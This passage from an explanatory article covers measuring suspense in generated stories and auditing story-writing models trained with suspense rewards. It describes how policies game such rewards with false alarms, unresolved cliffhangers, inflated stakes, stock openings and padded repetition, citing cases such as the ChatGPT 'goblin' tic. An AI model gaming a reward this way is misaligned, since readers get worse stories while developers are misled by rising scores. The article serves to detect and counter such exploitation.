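| The sluices open early that day | "Today the sluices would open at ten to four." | More suspense, because readers know the real deadline | Tell readers now |
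| The keeper is the children's father | "He had not seen his children for six years." | Less curiosity about the keeper, and a weaker revelation later | Keep the secret if the revelation explains his behaviour |
| The canteen has closed for the winter | "The canteen had closed for the winter." | None | Cut the hint |
| Nothing | The evaluator can't write one | None | Settle the fact or cut the hint |

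The evaluator should read to the end before writing the sentence, and should use only facts that the story supports. Having two people write it independently helps. If one writes about the sluices and the other about the children's father, the story probably doesn't establish what the keeper was hiding. Asking the model that wrote the story is less reliable, because it may invent an answer when asked, as the Hangman hosts did.

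Different readers should rate the two versions, since nobody can forget the keeper's secret after reading it. The inserted sentence should be plain, or readers may respond to its wording instead of the fact. A third group can read a version with an irrelevant sentence in the same place, to check whether the interruption alone changes the ratings. Readers should rate suspense and curiosity separately, because the same fact may increase one and reduce the other.

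If the scene loses suspense or curiosity, the secret served a purpose, but the evaluator still has to check the payoff. Under the mystery study's criteria, the revelation should explain what caused the puzzling event and leave no contradictions. A secret can keep readers guessing for ten chapters and still disappoint them if the revelation explains nothing.

Nobody appears to have validated this test on stories from a policy trained for suspense. Xie and Riedl's comparison of early and late explanations is the closest experiment, and its participants were almost evenly divided. An evaluator should therefore expect some disagreement and ask several readers about each scene.

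The test shouldn't penalize a story just for leaving a fact unstated. Bradbury never confirms that the jealous husband in "Ylla" killed the crew from Earth, but a reader can write "The husband killed them" and point to the passages that support it. No passage supports any particular answer about the keeper's secret in the last row of the table.

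## Recognizing danger that cannot change the outcome

A story can raise a danger and fully resolve it within a page even though the danger was never real. In the shallow-water crossing, readers learn exactly what the threat was and how it ended, so counting open threads or checking for withheld facts would not reveal the problem.

### What makes a danger count

Ortony, Clore and Collins theorize that people feel suspense when they fear a bad outcome, hope for a good one and don't know which will happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Paradox of Suspense* calls this the standard account. On this account, high stakes can make up for low uncertainty and vice versa, but there is no suspense without some of both. A danger therefore creates suspense only if readers care about the bad outcome and believe it could happen.

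*Readers as problem-solvers in the experience of suspense* (Gerrig and Bernardo, 1994) describes seven experiments in which people read about James Bond, or another fictional hero, in grave danger. The texts differed in how many escapes seemed possible. Readers reported more suspense when they believed the hero had fewer ways out, but their ratings of how likely he was to escape hardly changed.

Perhaps readers never seriously doubted that Bond would live. Whatever the reason, a scorer that tracks only the hero's chance of survival could miss a difference that they felt.

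A danger should also have a lasting effect, such as an injury, a broken promise or a lost boot. This requirement is based more on argument than on experiments. If threats never have consequences for the characters, readers have little reason to fear the next one.

### How Dramatis computes suspense from escape plans

O'Neill and Riedl (2014) turned Gerrig and Bernardo's idea into a program called *Dramatis*. It reads a story one action at a time, in logical notation instead of prose. It compares the actions with scripts, which map how familiar situations usually unfold, and looks for a bad outcome that may be coming. For example, a spy at a bar may get poisoned. The program then assumes the bad outcome will happen unless the hero prevents it, and searches for the plan most likely to work.

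The plan has to break a link in the chain of causes. In the reservoir story, the brother goes through the ice only if the sluices open while he is still on it. Ines could hurry him to the bank or get someone to keep the sluices shut. Each action in a plan has a cost, and the total cost of the best plan is the suspense at that moment:

suspense = cost of action 1 + cost of action 2 + …

The program rates an action as less difficult if the reader can easily recall the things it involves, because people tend to think that the first solution that comes to mind is the most likely to work. If the story has just mentioned a telephone beside the reservoir, the program rates calling the dam keeper as easy, and suspense is low. If the line then goes dead, the program has to use a more difficult plan, so suspense rises.

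O'Neill and Riedl tested Dramatis on scenes from three films. They altered each scene to give the hero more ways out, or to introduce them sooner. In *Casino Royale*, for example, Bond has been poisoned, and the altered version mentions the antidote earlier and omits his failed attempt to cure himself. Thirty-two people read both versions of each scene, rated each version's suspense from 1 to 7 and chose the more suspenseful one.

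| Scene | Readers choosing original / altered | Readers' ratings, original / altered | Dramatis scores, original / altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Casino Royale* | 31 / 1 | 5.59 / 3.23 | 20,526 / 7,468 |
| *Rear Window* | 18 / 14 | 4.90 / 4.73 | 4,176 / 1,170 |
| *Harry Potter and the Half-Blood Prince* | 23 / 9 | 4.83 / 4.14 | 27,428 / 16,293 |

Dramatis scored the original higher in all three pairs, as most readers did. But random guessing would get three pairs right one time in eight, and the readers' 18–14 split on *Rear Window* was not statistically significant.

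The sizes of the Dramatis scores match readers' judgments less well. Readers saw the least difference between the two versions of *Rear Window*, yet Dramatis scored the original more than three times as high as the altered version, the largest ratio among the three stories. Readers also found the original *Rear Window* and *Harry Potter* scenes about equally suspenseful, but their Dramatis scores differ by a factor of more than six. These totals would make a poor reward, because a reward has to compare different stories.

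Dramatis also needs somebody to translate each story into logic and supply the scripts. A developer today could instead ask a language model to list the hero's ways out after each page and check whether the list gets shorter. Both methods measure only how hard the escape looks at the time. If the threat later turns out to be a branch tapping on a window, the suspense already counted stays in the total.

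### Four forms of false jeopardy

A policy can stage danger in several ways without putting anything at risk. Most of these are also ordinary storytelling devices, so the table includes a case where each would be good writing.

| Form | Example | When it would be good craft |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | Something cracks behind Ines, but it is only a heron landing on a dead branch | She later ignores a crack that is real |
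| Threat cancelled by luck | The siren sounds, but the sluice gates jam | The jam floods the village upstream |
| Rescue that costs nothing | The brother falls in, and a passing skater pulls him out unharmed and leaves | The skater recognizes him and tells his father |
| Stakes inflated in words alone | "If they failed, the whole valley would be lost for ever" | The story shows how the crossing could affect the valley |

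Inflated stakes would raise scores most when the judge model relies on local cues, as the models tested by Matlin and colleagues seemed to. The other three forms can also raise the score from a forecaster, because its estimate of the hero's chances falls and then recovers.

### What five false alarms add up to

Suppose a forecaster gives a hero a 90% chance of surviving. A threat appears and the estimate falls to 40%, then the threat comes to nothing and it returns to 90%. This happens five times before the hero survives and the estimate reaches 100%. The squared changes add up to

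5 × (0.5² + 0.5²) + 0.1² = 2.51

The uncertainty removed is only 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. For a rational reader, the two quantities are equal on average, but here the first is almost 28 times the second.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, developed the test of rational updating that rests on this equality. At each step, the difference between the two quantities is

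excess = (2p_now − 1) × (p_now − p_next)

Each fall from 0.9 to 0.4 produces an excess of 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. Each recovery produces 0.1, and the final rise to certainty produces −0.08. The total is 2.42, the difference between 2.51 and 0.09. Most of the total comes from the falls, so the forecaster's main mistake is taking the alarms seriously.

If 40% were the right estimate, the hero would die in 60% of the stories that reached such a moment. If a policy's heroes always survive, the forecaster is wrong every time, and the excess does not shrink towards zero as the developer averages more stories. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin recommend the test only when the squared changes in the whole sample add up to at least 3.

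They also divide the average movement by the average reduction in uncertainty. They found a ratio of about 1.2 in forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events by over three thousand people. A story generator that often produced ratios like 28 would mislead its forecaster far more than world events misled those people.

A single story provides some evidence, but it is weaker. By Augenblick and Rabin's formula, a rational reader who starts at 90% has at most a 5% chance of a total above 1.64, and at most about a 2% chance of 2.51 or more. These limits are cautious, so the true chances are probably much lower. But they apply to a story picked at random, and a developer is more likely to notice the highest-scoring story out of thousands. One story also can't show that the forecaster makes a regular mistake, which is what a policy would exploit.

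Even a large average excess doesn't identify the cause, because random errors in the forecaster's estimates also add movement. The developer should read the passages where the estimate falls furthest and check whether the threats in them ever have any consequences.

### A reader who stops believing the alarms

People are harder to fool repeatedly. Suppose a reader thinks the hero has a 15% chance of surviving a real threat and a 90% chance if the threat is a false alarm. They begin the story as if they had already seen two real threats and one false alarm in it, so they give the first threat a two-in-three chance of being real. After n false alarms, the chance they give the next threat is

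2 / (3 + n)

The table compares this reader with a scorer that treats every alarm like the first. The last two columns show the sum of the squared fall and the squared recovery.

| Alarm | Reader's belief that the threat is real | Reader's belief in survival | Squared changes, reader | Squared changes, scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
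| 3 | 40% | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 33% | 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 29% | 0.69 | 0.09 | 0.50 |

By the fifth alarm, the scorer counts more than five times as much change as the reader experiences. The numbers are invented, and real readers may lose faith in the alarms faster or slower, but a scorer without memory treats every alarm like the first.

A judge that rates each passage separately can't take earlier alarms into account. A forecaster that reads from the beginning could learn to discount alarms, as the reader does, but it starts over with each story, so the policy could still earn the full reward for one convincing false alarm per story.

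### Suspense when readers know the ending

This arithmetic assumes that suspense depends on what readers believe will happen. But many people say they feel suspense during a film they have already seen. Philosophers call this the paradox of suspense, and it consists of three claims that can't all be true:

- Suspense requires uncertainty.
- Someone who knows how a story ends isn't uncertain about it.
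- People who know how a story ends can still feel suspense.

Genre makes the problem more common. *Toward a general psychological model of tension and suspense* points out that the good side usually wins in a Hollywood film, so viewers can often predict the ending the first time they watch.

In *Confronting a Paradox*, Delatorre, León and colleagues (2018) used their story about a boy waiting for a liver transplant to test how knowing the ending affects suspense. They gave it to 68 students in Spain and revealed the outcome to some of them in the first passage. The students rated their suspense from 1 to 9 after each of the 12 passages, then immediately reread the story.

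| Version of the story | First reading, ending unknown | First reading, ending revealed | First reading, everyone | Second reading, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both styles | 4.79 | 4.12 | 4.46 | 4.91 |
| Novelistic | 5.95 | 4.01 | 4.98 | 4.56 |
| Journalistic | 3.81 | 4.23 | 4.02 | 5.23 |

Revealing the ending reduced suspense on average, but much of it remained. Readers found the story more suspenseful the second time, although by then they all knew what happened to the boy. Delatorre and colleagues conclude that suspense comes from anticipating an outcome, while uncertainty produces curiosity, a separate feeling that often accompanies suspense.

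That conclusion is less secure because the two styles gave different results. Knowing the ending greatly reduced suspense in the novelistic version but slightly raised it in the journalistic one, and the increase on the second reading came entirely from the journalistic version. The statistical tests also overstate how certain the differences are, because they treat more than 1,600 ratings from only 68 people as independent. Still, the ratings are hard to explain if suspense disappears as soon as readers know the ending. Hoeken and van Vliet likewise found that a story by a professional author could create suspense in readers who already knew the ending.

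The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses four answers to the paradox of suspense. Noël Carroll argues that people need only imagine that the outcome is uncertain. This explains why a familiar film can still grip them, but not why the office scene in *Psycho* can be more suspenseful the second time, when viewers know what Norman Bates is about to do. Aaron Smuts argues that suspense doesn't require uncertainty and comes from wanting to affect what is about to happen and being unable to, as when viewers want to shout a warning. But some scenes are suspenseful even though viewers can't identify anything they wanted to do.

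Richard Gerrig, one of the researchers behind the Bond experiments, argues that people absorbed in a story fail to retrieve what they know about its ending. That seems unlikely when a scene lasts several minutes, or when viewers use their knowledge of the ending to spot new clues. Robert Yanal says people who know the ending feel anticipation and mistake it for suspense. His critics reply that nobody has shown how the two feelings differ, so he may only have renamed the problem. A good answer also has to explain why suspense usually fades with repeated viewings, which is difficult to do with either Carroll's or Gerrig's theory.

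Köppe and Onea compare a suspenseful story to a tightrope act. The audience may feel suspense even if they believe the performer is perfectly safe, because they can see that she is doing something dangerous that will surely end at any moment. On this account, suspense depends on readers continuing to vividly imagine that they are about to learn the outcome, even if they don't believe it.

Philosophers still disagree about the paradox of suspense, but an evaluator doesn't need to settle it. A danger isn't false just because readers are sure the hero will survive. Bond's readers may have been sure all along that he would, and they still felt more suspense when he had fewer ways out. The evaluator should consider both how the danger affects the story and how likely readers think the harm is.

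### Deleting the threat

An evaluator can check whether a threat changes the outcome by deleting it, from its first sign to the moment it passes, and joining up the remaining text. The evaluator then reads on and marks every later event that could no longer happen or would no longer make sense.

If the evaluator deletes the siren and the sagging ice from the complete crossing, the brother never falls in and comes home with both boots, Ines has no reason to lie down, and her watch hasn't stopped in the next chapter. The evaluator can delete the groaning ice and hammering heart from the shallow-water version, and the children still climb the bank as they do every afternoon.

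The idea comes from the critic Roland Barthes. In 1966 he distinguished the events a plot depends on, which he called cardinal functions, from those that fill the space between them. *Memory and Knowledge Augmented Language Models for Inferring Salience in Long-Form Stories* (2021) describes cardinal functions as decision points between paths with different consequences. A threat that passes the deletion test is one of these points.

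The evaluator should count events that the threat changed, not later mentions of the threat. The change should affect what a character can do, knows or decides. If Ines is "still trembling" a page later, the story has mentioned the danger again, but the danger hasn't changed what happens. Trivial harm isn't enough either, because a policy could easily learn to add a scratched hand to every false alarm.

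Otake, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Event Salience in Narratives via Barthes' Cardinal Functions*, automated the test. They delete a sentence and measure how much less predictable the rest of the story becomes to GPT-2, an early language model:

importance = [log P(later text, with the sentence) − log P(later text, without it)] / N

P is the probability the model assigns to the later text given the text before it, and N is the number of tokens in the later text. Otake and colleagues tested this method on 15 Russian folktales in which experts had marked the key events. The best version scored 0.280 on a measure of how highly it ranked the marked sentences, compared with 0.213 for random ranking. Ranking later sentences as more important scored 0.277, so the deletions added very little.

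A newer method works better on short stories. In *Contrastive Learning with Narrative Twins for Modeling Story Salience*, Sterner, Lascarides and Keller (2026) asked people to pick the most important sentence in each of 500 five-sentence stories. In one, Bob serves a tennis ball into Ricky's head, Ricky faints, and Bob brings him water. Without the serve, readers can't tell why Ricky fainted.

Sterner and colleagues trained a model to represent stories by their plots rather than their wording, then measured how much the representation changed when they removed each sentence. These changes had a correlation of 0.38 with people's choices, compared with 0.50 between two groups of people. Comparing each sentence with the whole story gave a higher correlation with people's choices, 0.44. Software can therefore help identify which threats to check, but a person should decide whether a later event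 depends on one of them.

Even a human evaluator can reject a good threat by applying the test too strictly. In the bomb story, Sam Levine walks indoors before his car explodes. If the evaluator deletes the bomb, the car doesn't explode, but Sam still gets home safely and nothing else in his life has to change. A strict evaluator would therefore reject the bomb, yet readers liked this story much better than the one without a bomb.

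When a threat has few lasting consequences, the evaluator should ask what would have happened if one detail had been different. The bomb had a 10-minute timer and Sam's drive normally took 20 minutes, so he would have died without the shortcut. In the shallow-water crossing, a slip would only have led to wet socks. A lucky escape can also pass this check. That is reasonable once, but the evaluator should be suspicious if luck saves the hero in every chapter.

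## Testing whether a rising score reflects real suspense

Nobody can apply the deletion and insertion tests to every story in a training run. If the average suspense score rises, the developer needs another way to find out why. An audit can do this in six steps, with the cheapest first:

1. Save checkpoints, which are copies of the model from different points in training, and have each one write stories for the same prompts.
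2. Rescore those stories with a scorer of another kind.
3. Compare the scores of complete stories with the scores of the same stories without their endings.
4. Count the devices that recur across unrelated prompts.
5. Edit the suspect passages and score the stories again.
6. Have people read whole stories from several checkpoints.

Developers have documented reward exploitation in several writing models and in ChatGPT. None of those rewards targeted suspense, so the cases are mainly useful for learning how a rewarded habit spreads and how to find it.

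### Checkpoints and a second scorer

A developer who keeps only the final model can't tell whether an earlier version was better. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a model trained on medical questions whose score on a separate test rose along with its training score until about step 240. By step 600, the test score had fallen from 31.2% to about 28%, while the training score had climbed to 72%.

The saved checkpoints should include the model from before training as a baseline. Each checkpoint should write from the same prompts, none of them taken from the training data, with the same length limit and sampling settings. The developer should keep the full text and reward of every story, since the fourth step compares stories written for the same prompt.

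Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) show in *Writing-Zero* how much a second scorer can reveal. They trained the same base model with two rewards for general writing quality. One was an ordinary preference reward model, which gives each text a single score. The other, used to train the model they called Writing-Zero, was a generative reward model that compares two texts. They tested both trained models on WritingBench, a public benchmark, and with a second scorer they had trained on human preferences for 211 writing requests.

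| Model | WritingBench | Second scorer | Mean length of response | Mean length of explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.89 | 1.23 | not reported | not reported |
| Trained on single scores | 8.87 | 2.83 | 1,872 | 417 |
| Trained on comparisons (Writing-Zero) | 8.29 | 3.84 | 1,292 | 58 |

The explanations are passages the model adds after finishing a piece to justify or praise it. They made up 22% of the output of the model trained on single scores, but only 4% of Writing-Zero's. Jia and colleagues also saw some of the single-score model's responses degenerate into gibberish. That model still got the highest WritingBench score of any they tested, so a developer who relied on that benchmark would have chosen it.

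The reward models' accuracy did not predict this. On a test of creative-writing preferences, the single-score model picked the preferred text 64.7% of the time and the comparison model only 57.5%. The more accurate model was apparently easier to exploit, but the two runs also used different training algorithms, so the reward may not explain the whole difference.

The second scorer for a suspense reward should work differently from the first. If a judge model supplies the reward, the developer can rescore the stories with a forecaster, because a second judge may overrate stories for the same urgent wording. The two scorers should also come from different model families. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that reward models with the same pretraining tend to make the same errors.

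*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) illustrates how hard this is to test. Its main results rely on a story judge from the Qwen3 family, and a follow-up used a different Qwen3 judge to check stories for 40 prompts in each of two settings. The follow-up was inconclusive, and the paper acknowledges that this check couldn't replace human readers or a judge from another model family.

If both scores rise, the stories may really be improving. But judges and forecasters, though quite different, can both give low scores to a resolution, so a policy can raise both scores by leaving it out.

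### Scoring stories with and without their endings

Before training starts, the developer can check whether the scorer favours missing endings. This takes perhaps 50 complete stories by human authors. The developer removes the final scene from each and calculates

ending effect = score of the complete story − score without the final scene

The ending effect for the reservoir story, with the invented rewards from earlier, is 62 − 78 = −16. If the effect is negative for most of the 50 stories, the policy can raise its reward by stopping early and will probably learn to do so.

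The same calculation can mislead when the developer applies it to the policy's own stories. If the policy has learned to end on cliffhangers, there is no resolution to remove, and the developer would delete part of the build-up instead. That would lower the score and make the ending effect positive, so the result would look best for a policy that never resolves its stories.

Adding an ending is a better test for the policy's stories. A separate model, the same one for every checkpoint, reads each story and writes one more scene that answers any main questions still open. A person then reads a sample and records whether the original stories had already answered their main questions. If 10% of stories needed the extra scene before training and 45% need it at step 200, the policy is stopping earlier, regardless of its score. The developer should count stories that reached the length limit separately,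 because the limit may have cut off their endings.

### Counting devices across prompts

One story with an open ending is weak evidence of exploitation. *LongWriter-Zero* (Wu, Bai et al., 2025) includes the notes its model generated before writing a 400-word ghost story. The notes mention "an unresolved threat" as a possible ending, which is normal for the genre. If the model's stories about weddings and lost dogs began to end the same way, the reward would be a more likely explanation than the genre.

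Wu and colleagues trained their model with rewards for length, writing quality and format, and it learned to exploit them in several ways. It used stock openings such as "Early morning...", which scored well on the writing reward. It reached its length targets partly by repeating passages with slight changes, despite a penalty for repetition. It also added sophisticated-sounding words that raised the score without adding meaning. Wu and colleagues don't report how often this happened, but they recommend that people regularly check the output for new exploits.

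A word search would easily catch the "galactic" stories that Baldo and colleagues found, but it would miss disguised repetition, such as that of a policy that had learned forty ways to say that someone is behind the door. A judge model can look for the device itself if the developer describes it, for example as "a sound that frightens a character and proves harmless".

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced a verbal habit to a particular reward. After it released GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI later noticed that the mentions were concentrated in responses to users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality. Those responses made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so they used the word nearly 80 times as often as other responses did.

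OpenAI then compared training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with others written for the same task. The reward for the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked.

The habit also spread beyond the rewarded responses. Goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in outputs without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI thinks some of the rewarded outputs later became training examples, which made the model even more likely to use the word. GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy personality.

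A suspense audit can use the same comparison. For each device and each prompt, the developer calculates

uplift = mean reward of stories with the device − mean reward of stories without it

and then counts the prompts for which the uplift is positive. Here are some invented results.

| Device | Stories with it before training | Stories with it at step 200 | Prompts with positive uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
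| The story stops before the outcome | 8% | 41% | 83% |
| A character has a secret that the story never reveals | 12% | 35% | 71% |
| A frightening sound proves harmless | 15% | 17% | 52% |
| The characters face a real deadline | 20% | 38% | 78% |

The harmless sound has hardly become more common, and its uplift is positive for only about half the prompts, so the reward doesn't seem to favour it. The other three devices have all become much more common and tend to accompany higher rewards. But a real deadline is a good way to create suspense, so we can use these counts only to pick out devices for a closer look, not to tell whether the generator is exploiting the reward or writing better.

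The developer should also read some examples before treating a device as a bad habit. OpenAI found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, but most of its model's mentions of frogs were legitimate. Counting the devices in ordinary tasks, such as writing a birthday message, would show whether the habit has spread there.

### Tracking setups and payoffs

Abandoned threads are harder to count because the evidence is something missing from the text. Yun and colleagues' method, Codified Foreshadowing-Payoff Generation, records each thread as a setup, a trigger and a payoff. The trigger is the event that must happen before the payoff makes sense.

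In *The Hound of the Baskervilles*, the setup is the unexplained disappearance of Sir Henry's boot. The trigger comes when the investigation uncovers the hound and the villain's need for something with Sir Henry's scent. The payoff is the revelation that the villain stole the boot to train the hound to hunt Sir Henry. In a serial about the reservoir, the setup could be that somebody opened the sluices early, the trigger could be that Ines finds out who had the key, and the payoff could be that the culprit explains why. Recording the trigger helps to distinguish a thread whose trigger hasn't happened yet from one whose payoff is overdue.

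The method keeps a pool of unresolved threads and repeats three steps:

1. **Select.** The program checks which threads' triggers have occurred in the story so far.
2. **Generate.** A language model writes the next scene, with instructions to include the payoffs for those threads.
3. **Update.** The program removes the threads that the scene resolved and adds any new ones.

An auditor could skip the second step and run the other two on a finished story. Any thread still in the pool at the end may have been abandoned. If the story has no payoff, the auditor would have to describe what would count as one.

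Yun and colleagues tested whether models could recognize payoffs as they read a text one sentence at a time. A model got credit if it identified the payoff within three sentences of the right place. The comparison method listed the unresolved threads in the prompt.

| Model | Threads listed in the prompt | Full method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.0% | 69.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.8% | 27.3% |
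| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.6% | 19.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 4.5% | 10.8% |

The small models are unsuitable for an audit. Even GPT-4.1-mini, using the full method, reported the payoff too early in 166 of 629 cases. This error is especially harmful here because the program would close a thread when the story had only hinted at an answer, making an abandoned thread look resolved.

The test data also make the method hard to judge. The 629 pairs come from summaries of 148 books, and summaries leave out most of the detail that can obscure a payoff in a full story. Every pair has a payoff, so the results don't show how often the method would detect a missing one. Newer models would probably do better, but a developer should test them on complete stories, including some from which a person has removed the payoff.

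Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, used a similar record for much longer fiction. Their models wrote stories of up to 100,000 words while updating notes on the characters, past events and obligations to readers, such as a planted clue or a promised confrontation. In stories of about 20,000 words, removing these notes raised the rate of abandoned plot elements from 0.53 to 0.84 per 10,000 words checked.

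Wan and Chen also found that judges overlook errors in long texts. A judge that read entire stories reported an average of 3.7 contradictions at 20,000 words and 9.3 at 100,000, so the count grew only two and a half times while the length grew five times. A policy could therefore seem to make fewer mistakes per page just by writing longer stories. To make scores comparable across lengths, Wan and Chen had the judge report contradictions only from roughly the last 10,000 words, while checking them against everything earlier. They couldn't limit the count of abandoned threads this way, because a thread can begin anywhere in a story.

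To test the judge, they planted 120 pairs of contradictory statements in the stories. It reported 119 in the right category, but it also reported a contradiction of the kind they were testing for in a quarter of the 24 harmless pairs planted as controls. The planted contradictions were obvious, so the judge would probably miss more of the subtle ones that models produce naturally.

*Lost in Stories* describes a less sensitive checker, which found 550 of 1,000 planted errors. Of the 622 errors it reported, 88% were real. Two professional web novelists found only about 14% or 17% on average (the paper gives both figures). But they earned one dollar per story and finished 200 stories in two days, so their results may reflect hurried reading more than human ability. The checker also can't distinguish an error from information that the author is deliberately withholding.

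### How many flagged stories are really exploitative?

A detector that catches most exploitative stories can still produce many false alarms. Suppose a checkpoint generates 1,000 stories, of which 200 are exploitative. If a detector catches 70% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the other 800, 80 of its 220 flags are false alarms.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitative | 140 | 60 | 200 |
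| Not exploitative | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

More than a third of the flagged stories are not exploitative, and the detector misses 60 exploitative ones. False alarms are a bigger problem early in training, when exploitation is rare. If only 20 of the 1,000 stories were exploitative, the same detector would flag 14 of them, along with 98 stories that were not.

The number of flags also hides how fast the problem is growing. Between these two checkpoints, it rises from 112 to 220, so it roughly doubles, while the number of exploitative stories grows tenfold. If the developer knows the detector's error rates, a simple formula corrects for them:

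exploitative share = (flagged share − 0.10) / (0.70 − 0.10)

This gives 2% for a flagged share of 11.2% and 20% for a flagged share of 22%, which are the true figures in the example. Results from real samples would be less exact.

To estimate the detector's error rates, people have to read some of the stories it did not flag, because the flagged ones can't reveal what it missed. If they read 100 flagged and 100 unflagged stories from the later checkpoint, they should find about 64 exploitative stories in the first group and 8 in the second. The developer should repeat this at later checkpoints, because the policy may have learned tricks that the detector doesn't recognize.

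### Editing the suspect passages

A device may accompany higher rewards without causing them. For instance, stories with a real deadline may score higher because they also have better plots. To test whether the device itself raises the reward, the developer can change it and leave the rest of the story alone. The insertion test for withheld facts and the deletion test for threats provide some of these edits, and the developer can also add a device to stories that lack it.

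Each edit needs a control that changes about the same number of words without affecting the device. Inserted text can disturb a scorer whatever it contains. Wan and Chen's judge reported some kind of error in 79% of their harmless pairs, mostly because the new sentences didn't match the story's style. The developer therefore calculates

effect of the device = change in score after the edit − change after the control edit

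If removing a vague hint lowers the training score by 9 points and the control edit lowers it by 2, the hint was worth 7 points. The developer then repeats the comparison with the second scorer and a few readers. If neither detects any loss of suspense, the policy is earning those 7 points without making the story more suspenseful for readers. If removing a deadline lowers both scores and the readers' ratings, the reward for the deadline is justified. One edited story is weak evidence, so the developer should repeat the test on several dozen stories for each device.

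### Having people read whole stories

Automatic checks can narrow down which stories to examine, but only readers can say whether they felt suspense. Reward models are a poor substitute for readers even in judging general quality, since Xia and colleagues found that they often scored stories by language models higher than stories by people.

The reader test should compare at least three checkpoints: the model before training, the version that did best on the second scorer, and the latest version. They should all write from the same prompts. Readers should know that no more of the story is coming, but not which checkpoint wrote it or what the developer hopes to find. The developer can ask them a question about the last page to check that they finished the story.

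It is better to test a story on two groups of readers, one that stops to answer questions and one that reads straight through, because stopping may change how the story feels. The first group pauses at fixed points to rate how much suspense they feel. Their ratings show where tension builds and whether it falls when the danger passes. If tension is still high at the last line, the story may have ended too soon.

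The second group reads without interruption. Each person reads two stories written for the same prompt by different checkpoints, in random order, and answers these questions after each one:

- How suspenseful was the story as a whole?
- How satisfying was the story, including its ending?
- How much would you like to read more of this story?

After reading both stories, readers also choose the more suspenseful one. The questions need to be separate because a cliffhanger can affect each answer differently. A fourth question can ask whether readers learned what they most wanted to know, to distinguish a missing ending from one they disliked.

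The table suggests how to interpret changes from an earlier checkpoint to a later one.

| Suspense | Satisfaction | Wish to continue | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | Same or higher | Any | The stories have become more suspenseful |
| Higher | Lower | Any | The build-up has improved but the endings have got worse |
| Same | Lower | Higher | More stories stop at a cliffhanger |
| Same or lower | Lower | Same or lower | Readers have noticed empty hints or false danger |

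These interpretations are inferred from experiments on human-written stories, and nobody appears to have tested them on a policy trained for suspense. The developer should read some of the generated stories before accepting any interpretation.

The test also needs more readers because many comparisons end in a tie. Jia and colleagues had people compare the outputs of two further models, one trained on comparisons and the other on single scores, for 166 requests. The first won 28 times, the second 18 times, and the other 120 comparisons were ties. A 28–18 split could easily happen by chance. Wu and colleagues' three annotators also tended to choose a tie when the differences were subtle.

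If ties are equally common in the suspense test, and readers with a preference choose the better checkpoint 60% of the time, the developer would need about 700 comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Asking readers to choose even when the stories seem close would reduce ties, although some of the extra answers would be guesses. Spreading the comparisons over many prompts is better than collecting hundreds of opinions on a few stories, because one unusually good story could otherwise decide the result.

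## Changing the reward so that exploitation does not pay

Once an audit has found a tactic that raises the score without adding suspense, the developer has to stop rewarding it. The four main options are to penalize the tactic, give credit for tension only after the story resolves it, aim for a set level of suspense instead of the maximum, and tie the reward to human-written text. Researchers have tried a version of each on writing models, but none trained a model on a suspense score.

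### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose a tactic raises a story's reward by g. A detector catches the tactic with probability d and wrongly flags honest stories with probability f, and each flag costs the story w. If the story would otherwise earn r, its average reward is

with the tactic: r + g − w × d

without the tactic: r − w × f

The honest version earns more on average if

w > g / (d − f)

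If the tactic gains 0.4 and the detector catches it 70% of the time but also flags 10% of honest stories, the penalty must exceed 0.4 / (0.7 − 0.1), or about 0.67. In the reservoir example, stopping at the scream gained 16 points out of 100, so the penalty must exceed 16 / 0.6, or about 27. With a penalty of 30, the cut-off story averages 78 − 21 = 57 points and the complete crossing averages 62 − 3 = 59.

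The audit's editing test supplies g, and its human check of the detector supplies d and f.

These numbers will change during training. If the detector recognizes some versions of a tactic more easily than others, the penalty makes those versions rarer. The remaining versions are harder to detect, so d falls. The example below shows the effect on a tactic that gains 0.4, with a detector that flags 10% of honest stories.

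| Share of exploitative stories caught | Penalty must exceed | Average cost to an honest story at that penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 30% | 2.00 | 0.20 |
| 10% | No penalty works | – |

A larger penalty can make up for a weaker detector up to a point, but it also lowers the reward more for honest stories that the detector flags by mistake. If the detector flags honest stories more often than exploitative ones, the penalty encourages exploitation.

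### Updating the penalties during training

A fixed list of penalties goes out of date as the policy finds new tactics. Baldo and colleagues designed a method called Dynalize that updates the list while training continues:

1. Every five training steps, a large language model called the proposer reads 32 recent stories, two for each of 16 prompts. It sees their rewards, whether each reward was above or below the average for its prompt, and the penalties already in force.
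2. The proposer looks for flaws that the higher-scoring stories have and the lower-scoring ones lack. It must find a flaw under at least two prompts and describe it so that a judge could recognize it in a single story.
3. A second check rejects proposals that overlap with existing penalties. At most one new penalty joins the list, called the penalty buffer, each time.
4. A smaller judge model checks every story the policy writes against the whole buffer.
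5. The buffer drops a penalty once none of the sampled stories triggers it.

The reward for each story is then

reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

The table compares training on the reward model alone with training on this formula.

| Training | Best EQ-Bench score | Final EQ-Bench score | Reward model's score late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
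| With penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

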